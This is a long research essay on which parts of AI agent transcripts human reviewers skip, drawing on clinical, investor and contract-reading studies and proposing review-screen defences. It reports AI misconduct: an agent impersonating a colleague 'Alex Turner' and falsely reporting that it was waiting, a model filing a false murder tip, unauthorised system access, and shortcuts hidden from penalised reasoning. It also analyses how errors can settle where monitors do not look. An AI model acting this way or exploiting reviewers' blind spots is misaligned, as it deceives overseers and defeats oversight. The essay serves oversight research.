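The reviewer has learned almost nothing, since the chance was already 80%. These numbers are invented. Looking at the process is sometimes very useful, because the list of steps may reveal that the agent skipped a requirement. But reviewers usually catch a wrong price or an old date only by comparing it with its source.

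Reviewers may also judge an agent's reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), agreement with an AI's answer was the strongest influence on how much people trusted its reasoning, even when the reasoning contained errors. Readers accepted missing steps particularly easily because they assumed the steps were too obvious to write down, so a reviewer who can fill in a missing step may not check whether the agent completed it.

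Explanations can add to this problem. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments describing the assertions did not improve the programmers' judgement overall. Poor comments led to less accurate judgements than good ones, yet they raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment.

It is less clear that a full reasoning trace persuades people to accept wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems too difficult for most of them to be expected to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The shares of wrong answers that people accepted, given below, follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

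| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing a reasoning trace increased people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only two, or about two judgements out of 100. On these figures, the trace helped people recognise good answers but did little to help them reject bad ones, although the study concludes that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right. The one-sided argument looks somewhat more misleading, but the groups were so small that even its five-point effect could be chance. People accepted roughly half of the wrong answers regardless of what they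 were shown.

### Short tasks and ordinary mistakes

All of these experiments used much less material than a long agent run contains. In the six-day research run described earlier, the main agent alone made 554 tool calls. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* checked one function at a time, and the reviewers in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* read files that would fit on two or three pages. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be one reason they seldom watched the agents work.

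Longer records probably make checking harder, because a reviewer has to find the relevant passage before judging it. But laboratory results could exaggerate the problem. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort. At work, the same person might check more carefully, and colleagues, customers or later tests might find what one reviewer missed.

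The errors were also ordinary. The web agent guessed a price, and the coding agent's defects were the kind a careless programmer might introduce. Neither experiment tested an agent that was trying to hide something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that describes possible attacks meant to exhaust reviewers with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Reviewers could catch far fewer than 39% of such attacks.

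No published study appears to have tracked where reviewers look in an agent transcript hundreds of pages long. The closest evidence is about single chatbot replies. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), people gave more attention to the early part of a reply than to the rest, and the screen layout changed where they looked.

The equipment for a longer study is becoming easier to obtain. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a free research prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. The prototype also records conversations with an AI assistant, so researchers could adapt it to track where someone looks while reading a real transcript.

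## Predicting which parts of an agent transcript go unread

No one has yet tracked reviewers' eyes through an agent transcript hundreds of pages long. A forecast of what they will skip therefore has to combine research on people checking small amounts of agents' work with clinical research on very long records of a different kind.

### A forecast for each part

This forecast is for a reviewer who has about an hour to decide whether to accept finished work. Someone investigating an incident would read differently. In the last column, "direct" means researchers observed or interviewed people using or checking an agent's work, "analogy" means the finding comes from clinical records, and "guess" means the forecast is based mostly on reasoning.

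| Part of the transcript | Expected attention | Finding behind the forecast | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final summary | Very high | Developers reviewed finished work far more often than they watched the agent | Direct |
| Plan | High before the run, low afterwards | Developers agreed on a plan, then treated it as an account of what the agent had done | Direct |
| Reasoning text | Low, unless something looks odd | Most developers never chose to look at it during a run | Direct |
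| Routine tool outputs | A glance | Developers took passing tests as proof, and hospital doctors read laboratory results very quickly | Part direct, part analogy |
| Long data dumps | Very low | Doctors gave imported data less attention even when it held more content than the plan | Analogy |
| Repeated file contents | Very low after the first time | Copied text is common in clinical notes, but its effect on readers is mostly inferred | Guess |
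| Compaction summaries | Low | None. They are short, but sit in the middle of the record and are meant for the agent | Guess |
| Sub-agent logs | Very low | Ophthalmologists opened 2.6% of the notes available to them | Analogy |
| Late clean-up steps | Low | Physicians may have grown less vigilant after a series of good drafts | Guess |
| Things the agent did not do | None, unless the reviewer has a list of what to expect | Programmers missed most silent defects, several of which were steps the code left out | Part direct, part analogy |

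The forecast is most secure for the final summary, since both the developers and the French physicians who read radiology reports relied heavily on the conclusion. But the agent doesn't always write the final answer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs from public collections. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the main agent, and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. The share among all runs, including successful ones, is presumably lower.

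It helps that people tend to read the plan, because plans are often at fault. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, the fault was in a plan or a policy, so returning the agent to an earlier state would have made it repeat the mistake. But a plan approved at the start can't show what the agent did after changing course.

The evidence on reasoning text mainly concerns developers deciding what to watch during a run. They may read more of it afterwards, but they may still not learn how the agent reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Some of what matters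 is therefore missing from the transcript.

Reviewers may also think the main log already covers the sub-agent logs, since it contains the main agent's instruction and the reply it received. Transect's built-in labels for sub-agents also come from the instructions, and Pilditch and colleagues caution that what a sub-agent did may differ from what the main agent asked for. In the invented run at the retailer, the label might be "checks exchange rates", which describes the request accurately but doesn't show that two of the rates were a month old.

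The prediction that reviewers will skip clean-up steps is the least certain. They may stop reading before an agent removes temporary files and restores settings, because the tests have already passed and they have what they wanted. These steps may deserve more attention because they often involve deleting things, and deleting the wrong folder can be hard to undo.

Skipping repeated file contents is usually sensible, but it can hide a small change between two copies, like the kidney result in the invented hospital notes. If a settings file appears twelve times and one line changes in the ninth copy, a reader who recognises the file and moves on will miss the change.

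### The chance of a catch

To catch a problem, a reviewer has to avoid all three kinds of miss described earlier, so the chance of a catch is a product:

chance of a catch = chance the record is opened × chance the passage is read × chance the problem is recognised

The second factor is the chance that someone who has opened the record reads the passage, and the third is the chance that someone who has read the passage notices the problem.

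Suppose that an agent deletes a folder of old invoices that nobody asked it to touch. If the agent mentions this in its final summary, the reviewer will certainly open the summary and will very probably read the sentence. If the deletion appears only in a sub-agent's log, the reviewer has to open that log and then reach the right line. With illustrative values:

Reported in the final summary: 1 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, or 57%

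Present only in a sub-agent log: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018, or 1.8%

The reviewer is about 32 times as likely to catch the same deletion in the first case. These values are invented, but some can be compared with real results. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* recognised the silent defect in 42% of all tasks, and in 86% of the tasks where their own checks had produced evidence of it, so 60% is a plausible value for recognition. The 10% chance of opening the log may be too high. The ophthalmologists opened 2.6% of notes, and at that rate the chance of catching the deletion would fall to about 0.5%.

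The same arithmetic gives an idea of which improvements would help.

| Change | Deletion in the summary | Deletion only in a sub-agent log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 1.8% |
| The reviewer recognises every problem they read | 95% | 3% |
| The reviewer opens every sub-agent log | 57% | 18% |
| The reviewer opens every sub-agent log and reads all of it | 57% | 60% |

Better training in spotting bad deletions would make reviewers much more likely to catch one in the summary, but hardly more likely to catch one in a log. Opening every log would raise the chance of catching one there tenfold, but a run with 79 sub-agents has many logs to open, and reading them all in full would take hundreds of hours.

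In practice, a reviewer doesn't know in advance which case they are in. If *q* is the share of unrequested deletions that the agent reports in its summary, the overall chance of a catch is:

0.57*q* + 0.018(1 − *q*) = 0.018 + 0.552*q*

A reviewer has a 51% chance of catching one of these deletions if the agent reports nine in ten of them, but an equally careful reviewer has a 7% chance if it reports one in ten. On these numbers, the catch rate depends far more on what the agent reports than on anything in the logs.

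The calculation uses the same chance of recognising the problem for the summary and the log. But an agent might describe the deletion in its summary as "tidied up unused files", which sounds harmless, while the log would show the command and the folder's name. The calculation also treats logs as being opened at random, though people often open a log because something already looks wrong, and then read it more carefully. If such a reviewer had an 80% chance of reading the line and a 90% chance of recognising the problem, the result would be 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2%, four times the original figure but still low.

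### How far the clinical comparison holds

The case for using clinical evidence is that clinicians and transcript reviewers both have too little time to read a long, repetitive record in which a short passage of judgement seems to make the rest unnecessary. People in that position will probably read selectively, whatever the subject, and favour the conclusion over data that software produced.

Clinical notes and agent transcripts are less alike in how they are organised. A clinical note has headings, so a doctor who skips the laboratory table at least knows they have skipped it. A transcript runs in time order, so it has no headings to show readers what they have skipped.

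Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent had logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who started at the end would see a long series of reports about waiting, and could easily conclude that Alex was slow to answer.

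This gap between cause and symptom seems to be common. In the 95 failed runs, the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run. That is about 22 steps in a run of 33, the median length for one group of these runs. Reading backwards from the result is therefore a slow way to find the cause.

These figures rest on annotations by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, with a separate instance reading each transcript in full. For 88 of the runs, the researchers could compare Claude's answers with human labels marking the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude placed the error's origin earlier than that step in 37 runs, which is not necessarily a disagreement, because an error can begin before the last chance to avert it. The figures also come from fairly short runs. Wang and colleagues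 dropped seven transcripts of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass".

Another difference is that the agent under review writes the summary, which can mislead people even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive them. In a sincere summary of the Alex Turner run, the agent would have written that it had asked Alex and received no answer.

Clinicians also usually know something about the patient, whereas people who delegate a task to an agent often have nothing to compare the result with. They are probably less likely to notice a problem, especially an omission, so clinical catch rates could overstate how often people catch problems in agent work. Some reviewers do have this background, such as a developer who has maintained the same code for years and knows it at least as well as a doctor knows a patient.

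The last difference helps the reviewer, who can search a transcript or have another AI model read it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts led Anthropic to three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August 2026 while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

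Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including sub-agent logs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. People reviewing the flagged transcripts at half an hour each would have needed 4.6 million hours, or about 2,300 working years.

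A scanner can therefore make it almost certain that something opens a given sub-agent log, which no human team could ensure at that scale. But it can't find a problem in a transcript that nobody included in the search, as the missing set shows. A first scan of this kind also finds only the signs its designers thought of. Web addresses are a useful sign when an agent is supposed to be offline, but they would help little with an agent whose job is to browse the web.

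Reviewers also have to believe the scanner's flags. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use for longer. In these cases the monitors had opened and read the material, but the reviewers didn't recognise the problem.

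On balance, the clinical evidence is a better guide to which parts of a transcript will get more attention than others than to how much of each part people will read. The eye-clinic figure of 2.6% is a good reason to expect that most sub-agent logs will go unopened, but it does not measure how many will.

### Mistakes that survive compaction

Compaction can carry an early mistake forward much as copy-forward does in clinical notes. If the summary contains a false statement, the agent may treat it as settled.

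Suppose the compaction summary in the retailer's run had included the sub-agent's report that the exchange rates were fine. The main agent would have calculated every later total from partly outdated rates. The next compaction might have shortened the claim to "currencies checked", with no mention of who had checked them or how.

An early mistake in a long run may pass through many compactions. The six-day research run had eight. If they were evenly spaced, a mistake that entered 18% of the way through would have come before seven of them. Any of those seven could have removed the mistake, since a summary leaves most things out, but a good summary would tend to keep a statement that later work depends on.

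There is little direct evidence on whether compaction preserves errors. Wang and colleagues note that an agent's memory can keep a false assumption alive and that other agents can then reuse it. In 72% of the 95 failed runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. Compaction would probably make this worse, because the contrary evidence may drop out of the agent's context while the false conclusion stays in. But these figures cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how often compaction itself preserves one.

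The nearest evidence comes from medicine. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, AI-written summaries made later summaries somewhat less accurate, and at NYU Langone, summaries of summaries mixed up dates. Both results make it plausible that errors build up when a model works from its own summaries, though neither involved an agent in the middle of a task.

A mistake carried into a compaction summary is in one way harder for a reviewer to trace than one that was copied, because the summary rewords what it keeps and may give a conclusion without the passage it came from.

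In another way, checking a summary is easier, because the full transcript still contains everything the agent lost. A reviewer can compare the summary with the text before it and see where it omits an instruction or presents a doubtful result as firm. Transect extracts compactions directly from the log without a model's judgement, so a reviewer can find every one. Even in a record of 13 million tokens, eight summaries are few enough to read in full.

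### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A case from 2026 shows how long a single action can go unnoticed. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. It entered a false recollection of seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

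ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police department on October 7, according to a police statement reported by ABC News. Two days later, the company disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions on real websites.

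News coverage gives the date of the discovery but doesn't explain what led to it. Anthropic had announced its scan of 481 million transcripts less than three weeks earlier, so a wider search may have turned up the tip. Anthropic said the scan found nothing else as severe as the security incidents, which is consistent with this possibility because the company considers the October cases significantly less severe.

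The most likely failure in the three-factor chain is that nobody opened the record. On August 31, four weeks before the discovery, Anthropic acknowledged a gap in its monitoring of evaluations. It had watched some high-risk ones in real time, but in general it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If it handled this run the same way, it may never have reviewed the transcript. A company that checks a random 1% of its transcripts has at most a 1% chance of catching a one-off event, however good the checker is.

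A reviewer could easily have read the tip, which was only three sentences long. Whether they would have recognized the problem is harder to judge. A person who read a made-up murder tip on a police website would surely have stopped, but a scanner looking for broken rules might not have, because no instruction prohibited using the form. The model also appeared to be doing its job, which was to invent tasks and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account at length, reports that the page had no description of the perpetrator for anyone to match, which shows that the tip was invented. A reviewer would have had to compare the tip with the page to notice this.

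The forecast in the table assumes that a reviewer is waiting for the result and will at least read the final summary. A run that visits random webpages to produce examples may have no such reviewer, so even the most prominent part of its transcript can go unread. The 72-day delay also comes from a case that someone eventually found, so it isn't evidence about similar actions in transcripts that no one has opened.

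Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police already had a record of the tip when Anthropic contacted them. They then found it among the website's submissions. It was labeled as spam, and the site had never forwarded it to them.

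## How a record can profit from what its readers skip

The false murder tip sat in an unreviewed record for 72 days, and nothing suggests that the model put it there to avoid notice. Problems can end up in the unread parts of a record by accident, because most of the work happens there; by selection, when editing or training removes only the problems that reviewers see; or by intent, when a writer puts something where readers are unlikely to look.

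### Accident

In the six-day research run, delegated work made up 89% of the tokens. If errors occurred at the same rate throughout, 89% of them would be in sub-agent logs, and reviewers will probably open very few of those.

There is plenty of evidence that readers miss accidental errors. The web agent that guessed the aquarium's youth ticket price gained nothing from readers' inattention, and neither did the doctors who left "will obtain MRI" in a note after the scan.

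### Selection

Correcting errors changes where the remaining ones are. Suppose that, over many runs, an agent makes 100 errors in its final summaries and 100 in its sub-agent logs. Reviewers find 57% of the errors in the summaries and 1.8% of those in the logs, the invented rates from the earlier example of the deleted folder. After each round of review, the team fixes the cause of every error they found.

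| Rounds of review | Errors in summaries | Errors in logs | Share of errors in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 43 | 98 | 70% |
| 2 | 18 | 96 | 84% |
| 3 | 8 | 95 | 92% |

The review did some good, since the total fell 49%, from 200 to 103. But a team that judged the agent by its summaries would see a fall of 92%.

Training can do worse than leave the unseen errors alone. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose that a shortcut, such as making a test pass without solving the task, adds 1 point to the score, and that a checker takes off 5 points whenever it notices one. With the same catch rates, the average effect on the score is:

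Shortcut in the text that the checker reads: 1 − (0.57 × 5) = −1.85

Shortcut elsewhere: 1 − (0.018 × 5) = +0.91

Training would then discourage the shortcut where the checker looks and encourage it everywhere else. This would happen even if the model had no plan, because versions that score better become more common. A harsher penalty would not easily fix this. It would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.018, or about 56 points, before the unseen shortcut stopped raising the expected score, and at that size each false alarm would heavily punish honest work.

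This is a toy calculation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a much more general mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning.

### The Gemini 4 Argon training run

In Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a real example, a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

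| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms for shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, but judging by the solutions, it had grown by a quarter.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many shortcuts went unmentioned. If shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The use of terms for shortcuts fell much further than that, so the model may also have described the shortcuts it did mention more briefly or in milder words.

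In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from view, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because the comparison Cheng quotes covers only what the model wrote about the shortcuts. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so the reasoning remained worth reading.

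None of this requires intent. Training favoured responses whose reasoning did not trigger the penalty, and a model can learn to leave out certain words without any information about who reads its reasoning.

### Training on human approval

An older experiment seemed to show the effect of selection on human readers directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that after a model was trained to win human approval, people with three to ten minutes per answer approved 18 to 24 percentage points more of its wrong answers.

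Later work has weakened that evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories in the reading task so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, did not receive the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

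Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three original settings, with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story text, as in the original setup, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original problem did not return. A checker with too little information may therefore train a model poorly, but it does not necessarily make the model misleading.

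They did not repeat the part with human readers, and they accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead. The original team told them that human evaluators realistically have limited information. That reasonably describes many reviewers, but the 2024 paper did not mention this limit, and its figures are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

### What investors overlook

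Intent is easier to study in human authors, who have written long documents for inattentive readers for many years. Public companies in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports, and much of the text repeats from one year to the next. Annual reports averaged 44,430 words between 1995 and 2014.

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, compared each report from those years with the company's report from a year earlier. Each month, they sorted the companies into five groups by how similar the two texts were. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the companies that had changed their text least and betting against those that had changed it most.

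This strategy earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month more than standard measures of risk would predict, or up to 7% a year. For changes in the section on risk factors, it earned up to 1.88% a month more, though Cohen and colleagues treat the results for individual sections as suggestive. On average, share prices did not react when the reports came out, but moved over the following months as the news reached investors in other ways.

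Baxter, a medical products company, filed such a report in February 2010. The year before, it had warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. Now it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price hardly moved until late April, when the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps. A recall followed in early May, and the shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

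Download records support the idea that investors had not compared the texts. The effect was weaker when more of a company's readers downloaded both years' reports, although this was statistically reliable for only two of the four measures of similarity. The effect also came mainly from companies whose reports lacked explicit comparisons with the past, such as "compared to last year". Financial tables normally print last year's figures beside this year's, but readers have to compare the text themselves.

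Investors' inattention is well established, but it is much less clear that the companies were hiding anything. Although 86% of the changes were negative in tone, Cohen and colleagues point out that shareholders often sue over bad news that a company left out. A company may therefore add a warning to protect itself, whether or not it hopes anyone will notice. Habit also plays a part. The paper cites earlier research in which companies at greater risk of lawsuits revised their cautionary language more, but did not remove old warnings when the risk fell.

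### Contracts that nobody opens

The motive is more obvious in contracts, because a seller can benefit from a clause the buyer never reads. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

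The software company PC Pitstop included a section in its licence that offered money to people who read it and got in touch. InsuranceNewsNet's *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* reports that four months passed before a user noticed the offer and claimed $1,000.

Some sellers exploit the fact that consumers skip fine print. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020) examined how ordinary people respond to contracts that come about through fraud, which is intentional by definition. In four studies, clauses that consumers had not read when they signed still disadvantaged them later, so an unread passage can be useful to its writer long after the reader has skipped it. The studies did not measure how often sellers write terms for this purpose.

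### From human authors to models

The findings about readers apply to agent transcripts better than the findings about writers do. People who review transcripts have the same limits as people who read company reports, and investors with money at stake have at least as much reason to read carefully as most reviewers do.

To exploit a reader's habits on purpose, a model would first need some idea of what the reader will check, and it could plausibly have one. OpenAI reports that "metagaming", its word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the task itself, has increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. It adds that metagaming is not harmful in itself, though a model would need it to get around monitoring. For example, a model may reason about how its work will be graded only to understand the assignment.

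The model would also need a reason. A company's managers may benefit if the share price stays high for a few more months, and a dishonest seller keeps the buyer's money. An agent has no salary or shares, so the nearest equivalent is whatever its training rewarded. Training could produce a habit that looks deliberate, so selection and intent are hard to separate in practice.

Lastly, the model would need control over the record. An agent writes its own reasoning, its instructions to sub-agents and its final summary, but the surrounding software normally records the commands it runs and their results. The agent is a little like a company that has to disclose bad news, because the evidence goes into the record whether or not it suits the agent. But investors can make money by finding a buried warning, and later events usually reveal the bad news. A reviewer gets no such reward for reading a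 sub-agent's log, and a wrong exchange rate may never be discovered.

### The case for ordinary error

A sceptic could still argue that intent hardly matters. Most of the known misses were ordinary mistakes, such as a guessed price, a function that ignores refunds, or treatments in the wrong order. These can cause harm even if the agent never considers its reader. Recent models may also be improving. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

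The sceptic is probably right about most misses so far. But the Gemini run is a warning that a drop in visible cheating can overstate the improvement, so any such measure has to include shortcuts that the model does not mention. People also know only about the misses that someone eventually found, and these will tend not to include anything a writer hid well. This last argument deserves limited weight, because it could justify any amount of suspicion without evidence.

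In principle, a team could tell the three routes apart by thoroughly checking a sample of both read and unread passages. Before any corrections, accident alone would produce about as many errors per page in each. Selection would leave more errors in the unread passages, and the gap would grow with each round of correction. If an agent were acting on purpose, its errors should move when it learned that reviewers had changed what they read. Real data would be harder to interpret, since sub-agents may make more mistakes because they get harder work.

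### Defences and their costs

Reviewers can choose some of the passages they check unpredictably. A fixed schedule that covers the neglected parts is enough to counter accidental problems. But if training has favored problems in those parts, or the agent puts them there deliberately, the choice of passages needs to follow no pattern that could be learned in training or predicted by the agent. In the toy calculation, the expected gain from the unseen shortcut falls to zero when the checker catches 20% of cases, because 1 − (0.2 × 5) = 0, and is negative above that rate.

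Reading randomly chosen passages takes time away from reviewing the final summary and the riskiest actions, and most of the passages will be uneventful. Random reading is also much better at finding recurring problems than one-off events. How much of it a team needs depends on how the team measures its catch rate.

Software outside the agent's control can keep the log. In the run where an agent renamed itself "Alex Turner", such a log would contain the renaming and the misdirected message regardless of what the agent reported. This protects the evidence from accidental overwriting and tampering. It also requires storing large amounts of text and restricting who can see it, because it may include passwords and customers' details. A protected log helps only if someone reads or searches it, and it doesn't ensure that the agent's reasoning text is honest or complete.

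A separate system can write the summary from that log. It would not share the agent's mistaken belief that it had asked Alex, so it would be more likely to report what happened. However, it would have to process the whole record again and could introduce new errors, and a summariser built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same things. If developers then tune the summariser to readers' ratings, selection starts again, because readers can't mark it down for omissions they didn't notice.

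Developers can also score the result or the full record instead of training a model on the displayed text alone. Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This is probably the most demanding defence, because checking a result properly may take an expert hours, while displayed text is quick to judge, and because developers have to leave some bad reasoning uncorrected so that it stays visible.

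Teams that use agents without training them can create the same pressure through their instructions. If a manager rewrites the instructions every time the agent admits to a guess in a summary, the summaries will soon contain fewer admissions, but the agent may go on guessing.

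## Designing the review screen to move attention

A protected log helps only if someone reads it, and what people read depends partly on the screen. In the experiment by Emén and colleagues, for example, physicians mostly followed the order of the menu. The designer of a review screen has to decide how to order the parts of the record and which to collapse, summarise or flag. Each choice draws attention to some parts of the record and away from others.

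### Putting the conclusion first

Most progress notes follow the SOAP order, which the physician Larry Weed introduced in the 1960s: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (examination findings and test results), Assessment and Plan. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* illustrates it with a patient who reports headaches and poor sleep. The clinician finds tender temples, concludes that stress and lack of sleep are the likely cause, and recommends pain relief and a regular bedtime. This order suits the writer, who has to reason from evidence to a conclusion, but a reader who wants the conclusion has to scroll past the evidence to find it.

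The APSO format moves the Assessment and Plan to the top of the note, and clinicians generally like it. *Successful Implementation of APSO Notes Across a Major Health System* (Sieja et al., 2017) surveyed clinicians at a Colorado health system that had made APSO its standard template. About 80% of respondents were satisfied with the format, both as readers and as writers, and 70.6% said it made relevant information easier to find. But only 18% of the 3,170 clinicians replied, and the questions about writing had no neutral option, so these figures may be too high.

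Clinicians can also prefer a format without reading it any faster. Belden, Koopman and colleagues (2017) report in *Dynamic Electronic Health Record Note Prototype* that clinicians in an earlier survey from the same health system described APSO notes as quicker to use, but timing them showed no difference.

*Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* reports an experiment in which 23 residents took about 11 minutes per patient. They were one minute faster with APSO notes than with SOAP notes. They were slowest when the order changed from note to note, taking 1.9 minutes longer than with APSO. A predictable order therefore seems to matter about as much as a good one. The experiment measured time and workload but not what the residents missed.

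In an eye-tracking experiment on section order, seven physicians read progress notes for four patient cases and then summarised each case aloud. They read in very different ways, and the time they spent on a section was unrelated to how much of their summary came from it. Seven people are too few to rule out a modest link, but a layout that makes readers spend longer on a section may not make them remember more of it.

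A doctor who supervises residents raised another objection on the medical blog KevinMD (2018). Supervisors have to read the evidence that other readers may scroll past, and this doctor found it jarring to start with the conclusion. People who review agents also have to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If the agent's final summary is at the top, they will read everything else with the agent's account already in mind. A safer order would be the original task, then the summary, then the actions that changed something.

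Moving the evidence down could also increase the amount of it. Sieja and colleagues mention, but did not test, a hypothesis that APSO notes accumulate more automatically filled data because the data is no longer in the reader's way. The same could happen to tool outputs placed below a summary.

### Folding away repetition

Software can compare each passage with earlier ones and hide the repeats, turn them grey or highlight new material. *Impact of a Prototype Visualization Tool for New Information* (Farri, Rahman and colleagues, 2012) tested highlighting with eight interns (doctors in their first year of training). Each intern reviewed a year of clinic notes for two patients and wrote an admission note, summary or referral. For one of the patients, the software coloured clinically relevant information that had changed since earlier visits.

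| Total over eight reviews | Without highlighting | With highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the record that interns could not find | 27 | 9 |
| Wrong inferences | 9 | 5 |
| Correct inferences | 113 | 107 |

The drop from 27 to 9 is large, but with so few interns, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the highlighting had no effect. The researchers counted missing information from what interns said as they worked, such as a remark that they couldn't find a result, so the count probably leaves out results that interns never thought to look for.

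Interns averaged 18 minutes with highlighting and 22 without, but this difference was not reliable either. The time saved came from the summary and the referral. Highlighting saved no time overall on the two admission notes, probably because writing one requires the patient's whole history, most of which is old.

One intern complained that highlighting vital signs was useless because they always change. Agent logs have the same problem with timestamps, process numbers and temporary file names, which software will highlight on every page if it marks every difference. *Discovery and Visualization of New Information from Clinical Reports* describes a project, backed by the US health research agency AHRQ, that used a statistical language model to pick out information that was both new and relevant.

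Belden and colleagues tested folding instead of highlighting. Sixteen physicians did timed searches of a clinic note in four layouts, and the researchers interrupted one of the tasks with a typical clinical question. Two of the layouts folded the long lists of symptoms and examination findings under a header that showed the number and names of the abnormal findings, and one click opened the full text.

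Physicians found the abnormal examination findings in a median of 12.2 seconds with a folded layout and 23.0 seconds with an ordinary SOAP note. Moving the Assessment and Plan to the top did not measurably change how quickly they found the diagnoses and orders.

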